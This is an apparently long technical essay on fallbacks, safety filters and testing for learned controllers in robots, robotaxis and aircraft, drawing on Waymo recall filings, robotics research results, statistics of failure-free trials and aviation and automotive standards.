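For automated vehicles, a safe end state is usually called the minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering association, defines it in its J3016 classification of driving automation as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car might reach it by stopping in its lane, leaving traffic before stopping, or driving back to its depot. The risk is minimal relative to what the car can still do. A car with a failed camera but working steering may be able to reach the hard shoulder, while a car without steering can only stop where it is.

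Stopping in a lane transfers part of the risk to other people. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 15.5 metres per second (56 km/h).

| Machine | What happens if it simply stops | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
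| Robot arm on a fixed base | It usually stays where it is, but may keep a person trapped | Stop, then release the joints so that a person can push the arm away |
| Car in traffic | Other vehicles may hit it | Leave the lane, then stop |
| Humanoid robot | It falls if it loses power | Crouch or kneel, then switch off |
| Aeroplane | It cannot stop in the air | Hold a safe speed and height, then land |

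Machine-safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to rest but leaves the power on. A robot arm with brakes that close when the power fails can use category 0, but a humanoid collapses when its power is cut. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 80 cm up, the fall releases about 470 joules, compared with the 1.8 joules that the draft limit described earlier allows for a mild impact over 10 square cm.

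The other two categories require the humanoid to keep its balance, either for the second or two it takes to kneel or for as long as it stands. If the policy that has just failed also balances the robot, the designer needs a second balance controller, which may be almost as complicated as the first.

The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. In 2025 it was still a working draft, an early stage before national standards bodies comment and vote, so it gave designers no settled requirements.

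An aeroplane needs a fallback that keeps working for minutes, because the aeroplane has to stay above its stalling speed, reach a runway or field, and land, with working sensors and controls throughout. A parachute like the one on Cirrus aeroplanes shortens this sequence, but only above a certain height.

### Robotaxis that stopped and one that did not

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had trouble both with cars that stopped and with cars that kept going. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and added to the congestion. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) notes that the company was criticized for this.

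Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late.

A fallback that is safe for one car can fail when many cars need it at once. Suppose the fallback is to ask a person for help, and each request takes that person a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour, about 17 people can answer them. If a power cut makes each car ask every two minutes, 500 people are needed.

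On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). WPXI reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek, where crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

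The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, whose software might slow them for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but not stop them. Slowing shortens the stopping distance, so it is a sensible response to poor grip or poor visibility, but in deep water it only delays the loss of control.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to stop sending cars out at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. A spokesperson said Waymo had "identified an area of improvement" and was working on further software safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The filing listed the final remedy as still in development, and NHTSA told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

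The filing does not establish that a gap in training data caused the failure at the flood. The car had detected the water, so the failure came somewhere between detecting it and deciding to stop. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank and did not mention training data. The cause could have been a learned planner with few examples of floods, a hand-written speed rule, or a detector that was too unsure of the depth to trigger a stop.

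### Closed freeway lanes

A second recall, covering 3,871 vehicles, followed in June. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

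Waymo said that in the May events the software had either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It did not say how many cars each reason applied to. The second reason concerns the choice of fallback, because a manoeuvre that avoids one hazard can lead the car into another. Waymo again left the cause field blank, so the filing does not show whether more training examples would have helped.

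The company restricted freeway driving and then updated the software to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the update.

The closed-lane incidents continued, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's motor vehicle department called driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents and was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic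 Control*).

The June update did not solve the problem. We can't tell whether it reduced the problem without knowing how many freeway trips the cars made before and after it. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week in the spring, so eleven incidents in six weeks is a low rate per trip, but even one car driving at speed among road workers could kill someone.

In both the flood and the freeway cases, Waymo's fastest remedy was to restrict where and when its cars drove. Like a built-in limit, this works even if the car doesn't recognise the hazard, but passengers also lose the service on days when the road is clear.

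### Safe now, but with no safe future

A fallback works only from recoverable states, meaning states from which the machine can still reach a safe end state using the braking, steering or torque it actually has.

Take a 60 kg humanoid standing with its feet together, whose ankle motors can produce at most 40 newton metres. To stop itself falling forward without taking a step, it has to keep its capture point within

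torque / (mass × g) = 40 / (60 × 9.81) = 6.8 centimetres

of its ankles. Suppose its centre of mass is 80 centimetres up and 4 centimetres in front of the ankles. If it is swaying forward at 0.05 metres per second, the capture point is 5.4 centimetres ahead and the robot can recover. At 0.2 metres per second it is 9.7 centimetres ahead, and the ankles can no longer prevent a fall. The robot looks the same in a photograph in both cases.

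The boundary also moves when the machine weakens. If hot motors can produce only 30 newton metres, the limit shrinks to 5.1 centimetres, and the robot can't recover from the slow sway either. A step would still save it in either case, if there is somewhere to put its foot. Whether the robot can recover therefore depends on the fallbacks the designer has provided as well as on the machine.

### SAFTER, a filter that checks recoverability

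In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) tested this idea on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, walking among obstacles. The robot's fallback is to let its commanded speed decay towards zero. If a robot is walking at 1 metre per second and its speed decays at a rate of 2 per second, it travels another 1/2 = 0.5 metres. It would hit a wall 0.4 metres ahead, even though it is touching nothing when the fallback begins.

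The robot's laser scanner supplies up to 120 obstacle points, and the filter predicts the robot's position at 20 moments during the fallback. This gives 2,400 future clearances to check, along with the present clearances, the final state and the limits on commands. SAFTER combines them into a single score using a smooth version of the minimum:

−(1/κ) × ln(sum of e^(−κc) over all the margins c).

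The result is never higher than the smallest margin, so the approximation is conservative. It can be lower by at most ln(N)/κ, where N is the number of margins. With 2,400 margins and κ = 100, that is less than 0.08. With a single score, the filter can also correct the command using a formula instead of a search. On a powerful graphics card, each correction took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 for a search that handled every condition separately.

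The researchers trained policies on five maps and tested them on three new simulated layouts, with 500 runs on each. The first had more obstacles than the training maps, the second had narrower passages, and the third had obstacles of new shapes and sizes with even tighter gaps. The researchers also ran 30 trials on each of two real courses. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

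| Training and filter | Small change | Medium change | Large change | Real course 1 | Real course 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Filter that checks the present state | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Recoverability filter with a search | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

Checking recoverability made a large difference on every layout. SAFTER's advantage over the most similar method is less clear, because the version with a search did better on the layout that had changed most. On the first real course, SAFTER reached the goal in 22 of 30 trials and another method in 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the second, SAFTER succeeded 23 times and the next best method five times.

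When the layout changed greatly, 38.6 percent of SAFTER's runs still ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. Its guarantee applies only to a simplified robot that moves exactly as commanded, and only at the moments when the filter samples. A real robot's legs follow commands less precisely. The tests changed only where stationary obstacles stood, so they provide no evidence about slippery floors, moving people or a faulty scanner.

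### How a correction can confuse the policy

A filter can prevent a collision but still stop the machine from finishing its task. Suppose a robot arm has learned to carry a sponge straight to a basket, and someone puts a bottle in the way. The filter pushes the arm sideways to miss the bottle. The camera now shows the basket from an angle that no demonstration included, so the policy's next command is unreliable and may lead back towards the bottle. The filter intervenes again, and the arm never reaches the basket. As with the misaligned grasp at the start, the machine's own movements have taken it outside its training data, but here the filter caused those movements.

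Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect on a real robot arm with two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle always blocked the direct route. They used two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and trained every version on 200 demonstrations per task. The table gives the percentage of 20 runs that completed the task without a collision.

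| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, no filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route, with filter | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Several routes without an obstacle, with filter | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Several routes around an obstacle, with filter | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, though π0.5 still finished 30 percent of the sponge runs and 45 percent of the drawer runs. The filter prevented all collisions, but π0.5 then completed the task only once in 20 attempts.

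InteR-VLA trains the policy on demonstrations that take several routes, for example curving to the left, to the right or over the top, so that it recognises more of the places to which a filter might push it. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the gain came from their variety. With obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or position, varied demonstrations still beat direct ones by at least 20 percentage points.

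A policy trained on these demonstrations still needs the filter. When the researchers removed it from the π0.5 policies on the sponge task, collision-free runs fell from 100 percent to 65–80 percent with familiar obstacles and 35–50 percent with unfamiliar ones. The method also requires someone to anticipate how the filter will change the robot's movements. Training on sideways routes prepares a policy for a filter that steers around objects, but probably not for one that limits how hard the gripper squeezes.

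Another approach is to brake along the planned path, which keeps the arm in familiar positions. Huang and colleagues point out that this cannot help when the path is blocked, because the arm has to leave the path to finish the task.

### Training with the filter in place

The policy can also learn directly from the filter's corrections. For their version, S2C, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Turning Safety into Competence*) first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the policy with this filter switched on and kept using the same filter afterwards. When the filter cannot find a safe command close to the policy's, it hands control to a learned fallback.

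The test was a game between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost immediately. In simulation, S2C won 76.5 percent of its games and avoided safety violations in 90.0 percent. The best of eight comparison methods won 56.0 percent.

Four of those eight methods were ordinary policies with the filter added only after training. Their safety improved by up to 22.4 percentage points, while their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In a second game, with one robot attacking and the other defending, adding the filter after training did more harm. One policy's win rate fell from 68.1 to 46.0 percent, and its safety did not improve. According to the researchers, policies trained without the filter keep producing unsafe commands in some states, so the filter intervenes often and disrupts their play.

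Wu and colleagues also tested S2C on a real robot against a human player. It succeeded in 70 percent of trials as attacker and 70 percent as defender, compared with 50 and 60 percent for the best alternative. With only ten trials in each role, these differences are too small to be convincing. The simulated results are stronger, but a 10 percent rate of safety violations would be unacceptable for most machines near people.

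Hobbs and colleagues penalised each intervention to keep their satellite policies from relying on the filter. Removing a similar penalty in SAFTER raised success from 61.4 to 76.2 percent on the layout that had changed most, but lowered it from 98.8 to 95.6 percent on the layout that had changed least. This may be because a policy trained to avoid corrections is less prepared for unfamiliar places, where it needs more of them.

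On the training maps, SAFTER's policy succeeded in 99.7 percent of runs with the filter on and 95.1 percent with it off. A designer should measure this difference for any policy trained with a filter, and treat a filter failure as a reason to stop the machine.

### Handing control back

The designer has to decide when the policy may resume after the fallback has acted. Returning control as soon as the margin is positive again can repeat the problem, because the fallback itself can restore the margin. When a car brakes in front of a flood, its stopping distance shrinks to zero and its margin grows, although the water is still there. If the policy then resumes, it may accelerate towards the water until the fallback brakes again.

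Measurement errors can cause even faster switching. Suppose a warehouse robot measures its margin ten times a second, with an error of up to 10 centimetres either way. If the fallback takes over below 50 centimetres and returns control above 50, control can switch at every measurement while the true margin is 50 centimetres.

A gap between the two thresholds, known as hysteresis, prevents this. If the fallback takes over below 50 centimetres but returns control only above 1 metre, the true margin must shrink by at least 30 centimetres between a return and the next takeover, even with the worst errors. If the margin can shrink by at most half a metre per second, the policy keeps control for at least 0.6 seconds. A larger gap lengthens this interval, but it can also leave the machine stuck in the fallback. In a narrow aisle the robot may never have a metre of margin, so it needs another way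 out, such as permission to creep forward or a call to an operator.

A delay works similarly. The rule might require the margin to stay above the upper threshold for three seconds before the policy resumes. The delay should apply only to handing control back, because a delay in taking over would use up the margin. Waiting to hand control back also keeps a stopped car standing in traffic for longer. The original MCAS software on the 737 MAX paused for five seconds after the captain's trim inputs before acting again, but the false sensor reading was still there each time, so the pause only spaced out the nose-down commands.

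The rule for handing back control should therefore require evidence that the hazard has ended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo changed the software, but Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because cars were still passing stopped buses, with most of the incidents occurring after the change.

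Another recall that month followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been obeying a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A hazard may still be present, or an instruction still in force, after the sensors lose sight of it. A safer rule would keep the car stopped until it sees the officer wave it on or sees that the officer has left.

When the policy resumes, it should plan again from the machine's present position, because many policies compute several actions in advance and those left over from before the takeover no longer fit. A low speed limit for the first few seconds gives the fallback more room to intervene if the policy makes the same mistake again. The designer can also have the machine count takeovers and, after three in a minute, for example, stay in its safe state until a person has checked it. This requires people to be available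 for the checks, and the San Francisco power cut showed how quickly a single event can overwhelm them.

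## Testing the margin and judging the evidence

The calculations behind a margin, a filter or a fallback can be wrong, so someone has to check whether the protection that a designer claims is real. This assessor may be a regulator, a customer or a colleague. It helps to work in this order:

1. Write down the claim and the conditions it assumes.
2. Test each protection alone, while the policy sends the worst commands it can.
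3. Repeat those tests with corrupted sensors and changed physics.
4. Test the whole machine.
5. Keep measuring the margin in service.

### Stating a claim that a test can disprove

A testable safety claim specifies the harm, the margin and the conditions, so "safe in bad weather" is too vague to test. For the vehicle that sees 30 metres ahead, a testable claim might read: "At up to 9 metres per second, on any surface that allows braking of at least 2 m/s², the vehicle stops at least 5 metres short of a stationary obstacle."

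The earlier formula supports this claim. The vehicle travels 4.5 metres in its reaction time of half a second and 20.25 metres while braking, which leaves a margin of 5.25 metres within the 30-metre detection range. The margin almost disappears if the sensor detects the obstacle at only 25 metres, or if the surface allows braking of only 1.6 m/s². An extra delay of 0.6 seconds eliminates it. The tests should therefore measure detection range, grip and delay separately, as well as whether the vehicle stops.

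### Giving each protection the worst commands

Engineers can test a protection alone by replacing the learned policy with a test program. The program commands full acceleration towards the obstacle, flips between extreme commands at every step, repeats an old command as if the policy had frozen, or sends nothing. The result then doesn't depend on how well the policy behaves. Similarly, in the FAA's spin-resistance test, the pilot holds full rudder for seven seconds.

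Engineers should also look for physical conditions that could defeat the protection. A cap on motor speed may not hold on a steep downhill slope, where gravity can push the machine past the cap. For a robot arm, engineers can command full torque against a force gauge with the arm extended to several distances and compare the readings with the contact limit. They should test a fallback from the edge of the range of states where it is supposed to work, because a fallback that succeeds only from the middle adds little protection.

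One protection can hide a fault in another. If a filter overestimates grip but a speed cap keeps the vehicle slow, every test with both turned on may pass. The fault appears when someone raises the cap. Engineers should test the filter with the cap off, in simulation or against a soft obstacle if the real test would be dangerous.

### Corrupted sensors and shifted loads

The next tests change what the machine senses and how it responds. Engineers can freeze a camera image, add an error to a distance reading, delay commands, or move the load. They should continue past the claimed limits to find where the margin reaches zero. If the example vehicle starts hitting obstacles when braking falls to 1.9 m/s², instead of just below 1.6, the margin calculation has missed something.

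The type of sensor error matters as well as its size. In *Enhanced Safety Through AI*, Koopman and Zammit-Mangion trained a neural network to fly a simulated Airbus A320 to a target height and speed. In a second version, they added an opposing network, the Gremlin, which could shift the angle-of-attack reading by up to 10 degrees either way and was rewarded when the aircraft stalled. They then started both versions in a stall, 100 times at each of four heights.

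| Angle-of-attack reading | Ordinary training: seconds until below 15° | Ordinary training: runs reaching target speed | Gremlin training: seconds until below 15° | Gremlin training: runs reaching target speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 100% | 10.2 | 90% |
| Random errors | 0.7 | 90% | 10.5 | 91% |
| Drifting down | 35.2 | 0% | 10.2 | 93% |
| Drifting up | 35.8 | 0% | 10.5 | 91% |

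Tests with only random errors would have shown little wrong with the first version in these figures, although its commands became erratic. It failed completely under a steady drift. Training against the Gremlin fixed this weakness, and with a correct sensor it also raised the share of runs that returned to the target height from 32 to 82 percent. But after this training the aircraft took about 10 seconds to bring its angle of attack below 15 degrees, up from half a second.

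The researchers also moved the aircraft's centre of gravity 50 inches (1.3 metres) forward or back, a change neither version had been trained on. They report that the Gremlin-trained version reached the target speed in every run at 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000 feet, but in only 47 percent of runs at 32,000 feet. Tests at a single height could have missed this drop. The simulation did not model spins or angles of attack above 30 degrees, so it cannot show what would happen in a deeper stall.

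In early experiments, the network learned to fly just below the critical angle until the researchers added a small reward for staying away from it. A policy that flies that close to the critical angle can pass every test with almost no margin left. Testers should therefore record the smallest margin in each run as well as whether the run failed.

### Searching for failures

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare weaknesses. If one combination of conditions in 10,000 causes a crash, 1,000 random runs have about a 10 percent chance of including it. An adversarial search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. Software varies simulated conditions such as grip, load, lighting and obstacle position, and scores each run by its smallest margin. It keeps the changes that reduce the margin and repeats until the machine fails or the computing budget runs out. Engineers then try the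 worst cases on the real machine, because some will result from faults in the simulator.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) applies this to the shapes of objects. A vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, picks points on an object to push or pull. An optimiser then searches for small shape changes that make the robot fail. The method found severe failures that standard evaluations had missed in policies for grasping objects, inserting parts precisely and opening drawers.

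Such searches can handle complicated systems because they only need to run the system. Valentin and colleagues note that these searches were an important part of the safety case for ACAS X, which advises pilots on how to avoid mid-air collisions.

The share of runs that fail in a search is not a failure rate, because the search is designed to find failures. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the assessor knows that it could have found one. A simple check is to plant a known fault, such as a wrong braking figure in the filter, and see whether the search finds it.

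### How far robot policies degrade

Recent benchmarks change one thing at a time and measure how much worse learned policies perform. Many build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats these tasks with seven kinds of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a policy called ABot-M0 on both sets without retraining it in between.

| What changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
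| Nothing | 96.8% |
| Lighting | 94.9% |
| Background | 94.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 83.9% |
| Layout of the objects | 79.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 60.8% |
| Average over all changes, including sensor noise | 80.0% |

The policy failed in about 3 percent of ordinary runs but in 39 percent of runs with a new starting position. The categories differ in difficulty, so the table does not prove that geometry is harder for the policy than lighting. But *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern across six models, whose success averaged 58 percent after camera changes and 60 percent after changes to the robot. The paper suggests that networks can largely handle changes in appearance, whereas moving the camera or changing the robot alters how positions in the image relate to movements.

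Scores on unchanged tasks are a poor guide to these losses. In the same benchmark, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest on the unchanged tasks but fell to 73.9 percent when the tasks were changed. OpenPI ranked below several models on the unchanged tasks but scored highest on the changed ones, at 85.3 percent.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) covers faults in sensing and control as well. On average, seven policies kept only 33 percent of their normal success rate when something blocked part of the view, 39 percent when the reported position of the gripper was wrong, and 48 percent when commands arrived late. They kept 70 percent when the objects' dynamics changed and 78 percent when a distracting object appeared. The overall success rate of one policy, AVA-VLA, fell from 95 to 50 percent.

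Designers can reduce a performance loss once they know about it. On a set of two-armed tasks, new camera positions lowered the success rate of the widely used π0.5 policy by 16 percentage points, but lowered that of *VersaCamVLA* (2026), a policy built for varying cameras, by less than one. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) raised a robot agent's success on LIBERO-Plus from 86.7 to 95.8 percent by giving it demonstration clips to consult. The reported percentages are consistent with 120 test variants, about 17 of them with changed lighting. If so, the gain under changed lighting, from 76.5 to 94.1 percent, would be three more successes.

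Results on real robots vary by task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested robot arms with a camera position not included in training. A robot given ordinary training on several views placed headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts. The paper's method raised this to 14 of 30. It succeeded in all 30 attempts with a laptop lid, which is larger and guides the movement through contact.

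These benchmarks use robot arms, so they provide no evidence about a walking robot on new terrain. They also become easier to pass once designers train controllers for the changes in them. An assessor should therefore keep some kinds of change secret until the final test.

### The whole machine, before and after release

Protections that work on their own can still interfere with each other or with the policy. The filter that kept a robot arm from hitting a bottle also moved the arm into positions where its policy no longer worked. Tests of the complete machine should use the real computers, sensors and actuators, and include both worst-case and average delays.

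Testers should also count how often each protection acts. Suppose a vehicle completes 3,000 runs without a collision, but its filter intervenes in only 20 of them. The other 2,980 runs provide almost no evidence about whether the filter works. Even if all 20 interventions succeeded, the filter could still fail in up to about 14 percent of interventions, by the calculation in the next section.

In service, the operator can compare the smallest margin on each trip with the claimed margin. If the claimed margin is 5 metres but the vehicle sometimes stops with 2 metres to spare, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. The operator should also record conditions outside the tested range and keep counting incidents after a repair. Incidents continued, for example, after Waymo's June update for closed freeway lanes.

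### What a run of clean tests proves

If a machine fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95 percent confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A higher failure rate is possible, but it would produce such a failure-free record less than one time in 20.

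| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 31 | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

NASA's 31 failed attempts to spin the modified Yankee belong in the second row, if they were independent. The 14 test points on the modified F-16 would belong in the first row if they had all been clean, independent trials of the same thing. The 30 successes with the laptop lid are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent. To support a claim of one failure in a million hours, a machine would have to run continuously for about three million hours, or 340 years, without a failure.

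One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs roughly 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support a rate of one in 1,000. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version of the machine. They can keep the earlier trials only if they can show that the fix does not affect those results.

Repeated trials may also provide less information than the same number of independent trials. If a vehicle drives 30 routes 100 times each and always gets the same result on a given route, the 3,000 runs contain only 30 independent results. The bound is then about 9.5 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

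### Why chosen tests are not random draws

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which the machine will work, but test pilots and engineers usually choose their test points. They may choose hard ones, as NASA's pilots did when they tried to spin an aircraft. A series of hard tests without a failure can be more reassuring than the same number of ordinary flights without one. But it does not give the failure rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often such hard situations occur in ordinary use. Easy test points can make a weak machine look safe.

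Random sampling can also miss rare conditions. If a flood blocks the road on one trip in 10,000, there is a 74 percent chance that 3,000 random trips will include no flood. A vehicle that drives into the water every time could therefore still have a perfect record. The overall bound of 0.1 percent would be correct, since floods are rarer than that, but it would not show that the vehicle always fails in floods.

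If the testers never thought of floods and tested only on dry roads, even that overall bound does not apply to the vehicle's real use, and more dry runs cannot fix this. The assessor has to look for missing conditions in other sources, such as accident reports, outside reviews, and records of what similar machines have encountered in service.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set, including untested inputs. For example, it might prove that a network never steers by more than 1 degree when the car's measured position is within 5 centimetres of the lane's centre. The proof does not cover a position 10 centimetres from the centre or show that the measurement is correct.

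For camera images, the set often consists of small changes to a known picture, such as changing each brightness value by at most 0.01. Fog changes many values by far more, so a network can pass this test and fail in fog. Large networks are also hard to verify. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an early verification tool, Reluplex, that proved ten properties of small collision-avoidance networks, but its computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

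Christensen and colleagues' own approach suits tasks with a finite list of inputs. ACAS X takes its advice from a table that needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory even in reduced form, while current aircraft computers have a few hundred megabytes. Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce two simplified tables, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the tables at every entry and built a safety net that stores the correct advice for each entry a network got wrong. In operation, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

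The networks gave the right advice for 99.65 percent of the entries for turns and 97.77 percent of those for climbs and descents. The two safety nets handle the rest, roughly 7,500 entries for turns and 810,000 for climbs and descents, so the advice matches the tables at every entry. The complete systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, respectively. A less accurate network would need a larger safety net but would not make the advice less reliable.

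The guarantee covers only the grid of points in the table. An aircraft between two points gets the advice for the nearest one, and the method does not prove that this advice is right for the aircraft's exact position. It also does not prove that the table or the aircraft's sensors are correct. The simplified table for turns assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (118 knots), whereas the standards for the real system cover speeds up to 600 knots. The method cannot work for a camera, because even an image of only 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, too many to check one by one.

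### Checking a safety certificate during operation

Engineers can also prove that the machine stays safe by verifying that a function called a certificate, such as a control barrier function, meets certain conditions. When the function is a neural network, they must check the conditions in every relevant state. As in reachability analysis, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables.

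*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks only the states the machine could reach soon. At each observation, the monitor calculates a region that contains every possible path over the time the fallback needs plus two observation intervals. It then verifies the certificate throughout that region. For a car that needs 2.5 seconds to brake and observes every tenth of a second, the region covers the next 2.7 seconds. If the monitor finds a possible violation, the fallback still has time to act.

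The proof holds only if each check finishes within one observation interval and the region contains every state the machine can reach. A region calculated for dry asphalt may leave out the path of a car sliding on ice, and the proof then no longer applies. A larger region makes this less likely but causes more false alarms. The method does not need access to the policy, so changing the policy does not require rechecking the entire state space.

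### What the standards ask

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) is the main aviation document on runtime assurance. It applies mainly to drones, and its term for the fallback is "recovery function". ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

F3269 requires the designer to work out the system's coverage:

coverage = (conditions where some monitor detects the problem) ∩ (conditions where some recovery function works).

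The symbol ∩ means that both must hold. If the monitors and the recovery functions each cover 90 percent of conditions, but their gaps do not overlap, the system covers only 80 percent. The drone may use the arrangement only in the conditions that the system covers. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, check incoming data for consistency, and detect failures in the protection itself. The practice recommends defining an acceptable false-alarm rate and warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

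Standards for the learned components are less settled. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its guidance on machine learning. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA asks for measurable limits on errors with new data, tests against written requirements, and evidence of stable behaviour across the entire operating domain, including rare cases. EASA also acknowledges that the available statistical limits are usually too loose for large networks.

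EASA published a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, and operations without a person present. A separate notice from November 2025 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026, but EASA's September 2026 summary of its work mentions only the first.

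SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983 or ED-324, for aviation systems that contain machine learning. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after release. The first issue also excludes functions above assurance level C, meaning those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Policies trained by trial and error are left for a second issue. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026.

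For road vehicles, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that cannot distinguish ice from wet asphalt. It calls for developers to reduce known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, ranks below a full international standard and covers AI components in cars, including their training data. UL 4600, first published in 2020 and in its third edition in 2023, calls for makers of autonomous products to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. It does not specify how many test miles would show that a vehicle is safe.

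### Questions for an assessor

- Under which conditions does the claimed margin hold, and what should nobody use the machine for?
- What was the smallest margin in any test, and what caused it?
- Did each protection work with the others switched off and the policy sending its worst commands?
- Which single fault could disable both the policy and its protection, and has anyone tested it?
- Who chose the test conditions, and which of them did the designer not know in advance?
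- How many independent trials were there, how many failed, and did the machine change between them?
- What does each mathematical proof assume about the inputs, the sensors and the machine's motion?
- Which measurement in service would lead the operator to withdraw the claim?

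## Where the comparison with aircraft holds and where it fails

The idea of a stall-resistant controller depends on an argument from analogy:

1. Aircraft became safer because designers kept them away from a known dangerous regime, the stall.
2. Learned controllers have a dangerous regime of the same kind.
3. The methods that protected aircraft should therefore protect learned controllers too.

The evidence supports each of the two premises only in part.

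### Did avoiding stalls make aircraft safer?

*Breaking the Stall* (Smith, 2025) reports that the rate of fatal airline accidents per departure has fallen by 93 percent in 50 years. It attributes 41 to 65 percent of airline deaths to loss of control in flight, and 43 percent of those to stalls, so stalls still account for roughly 18 to 28 percent of all airline deaths. In almost half of the stall deaths, the crew's response made the situation worse.

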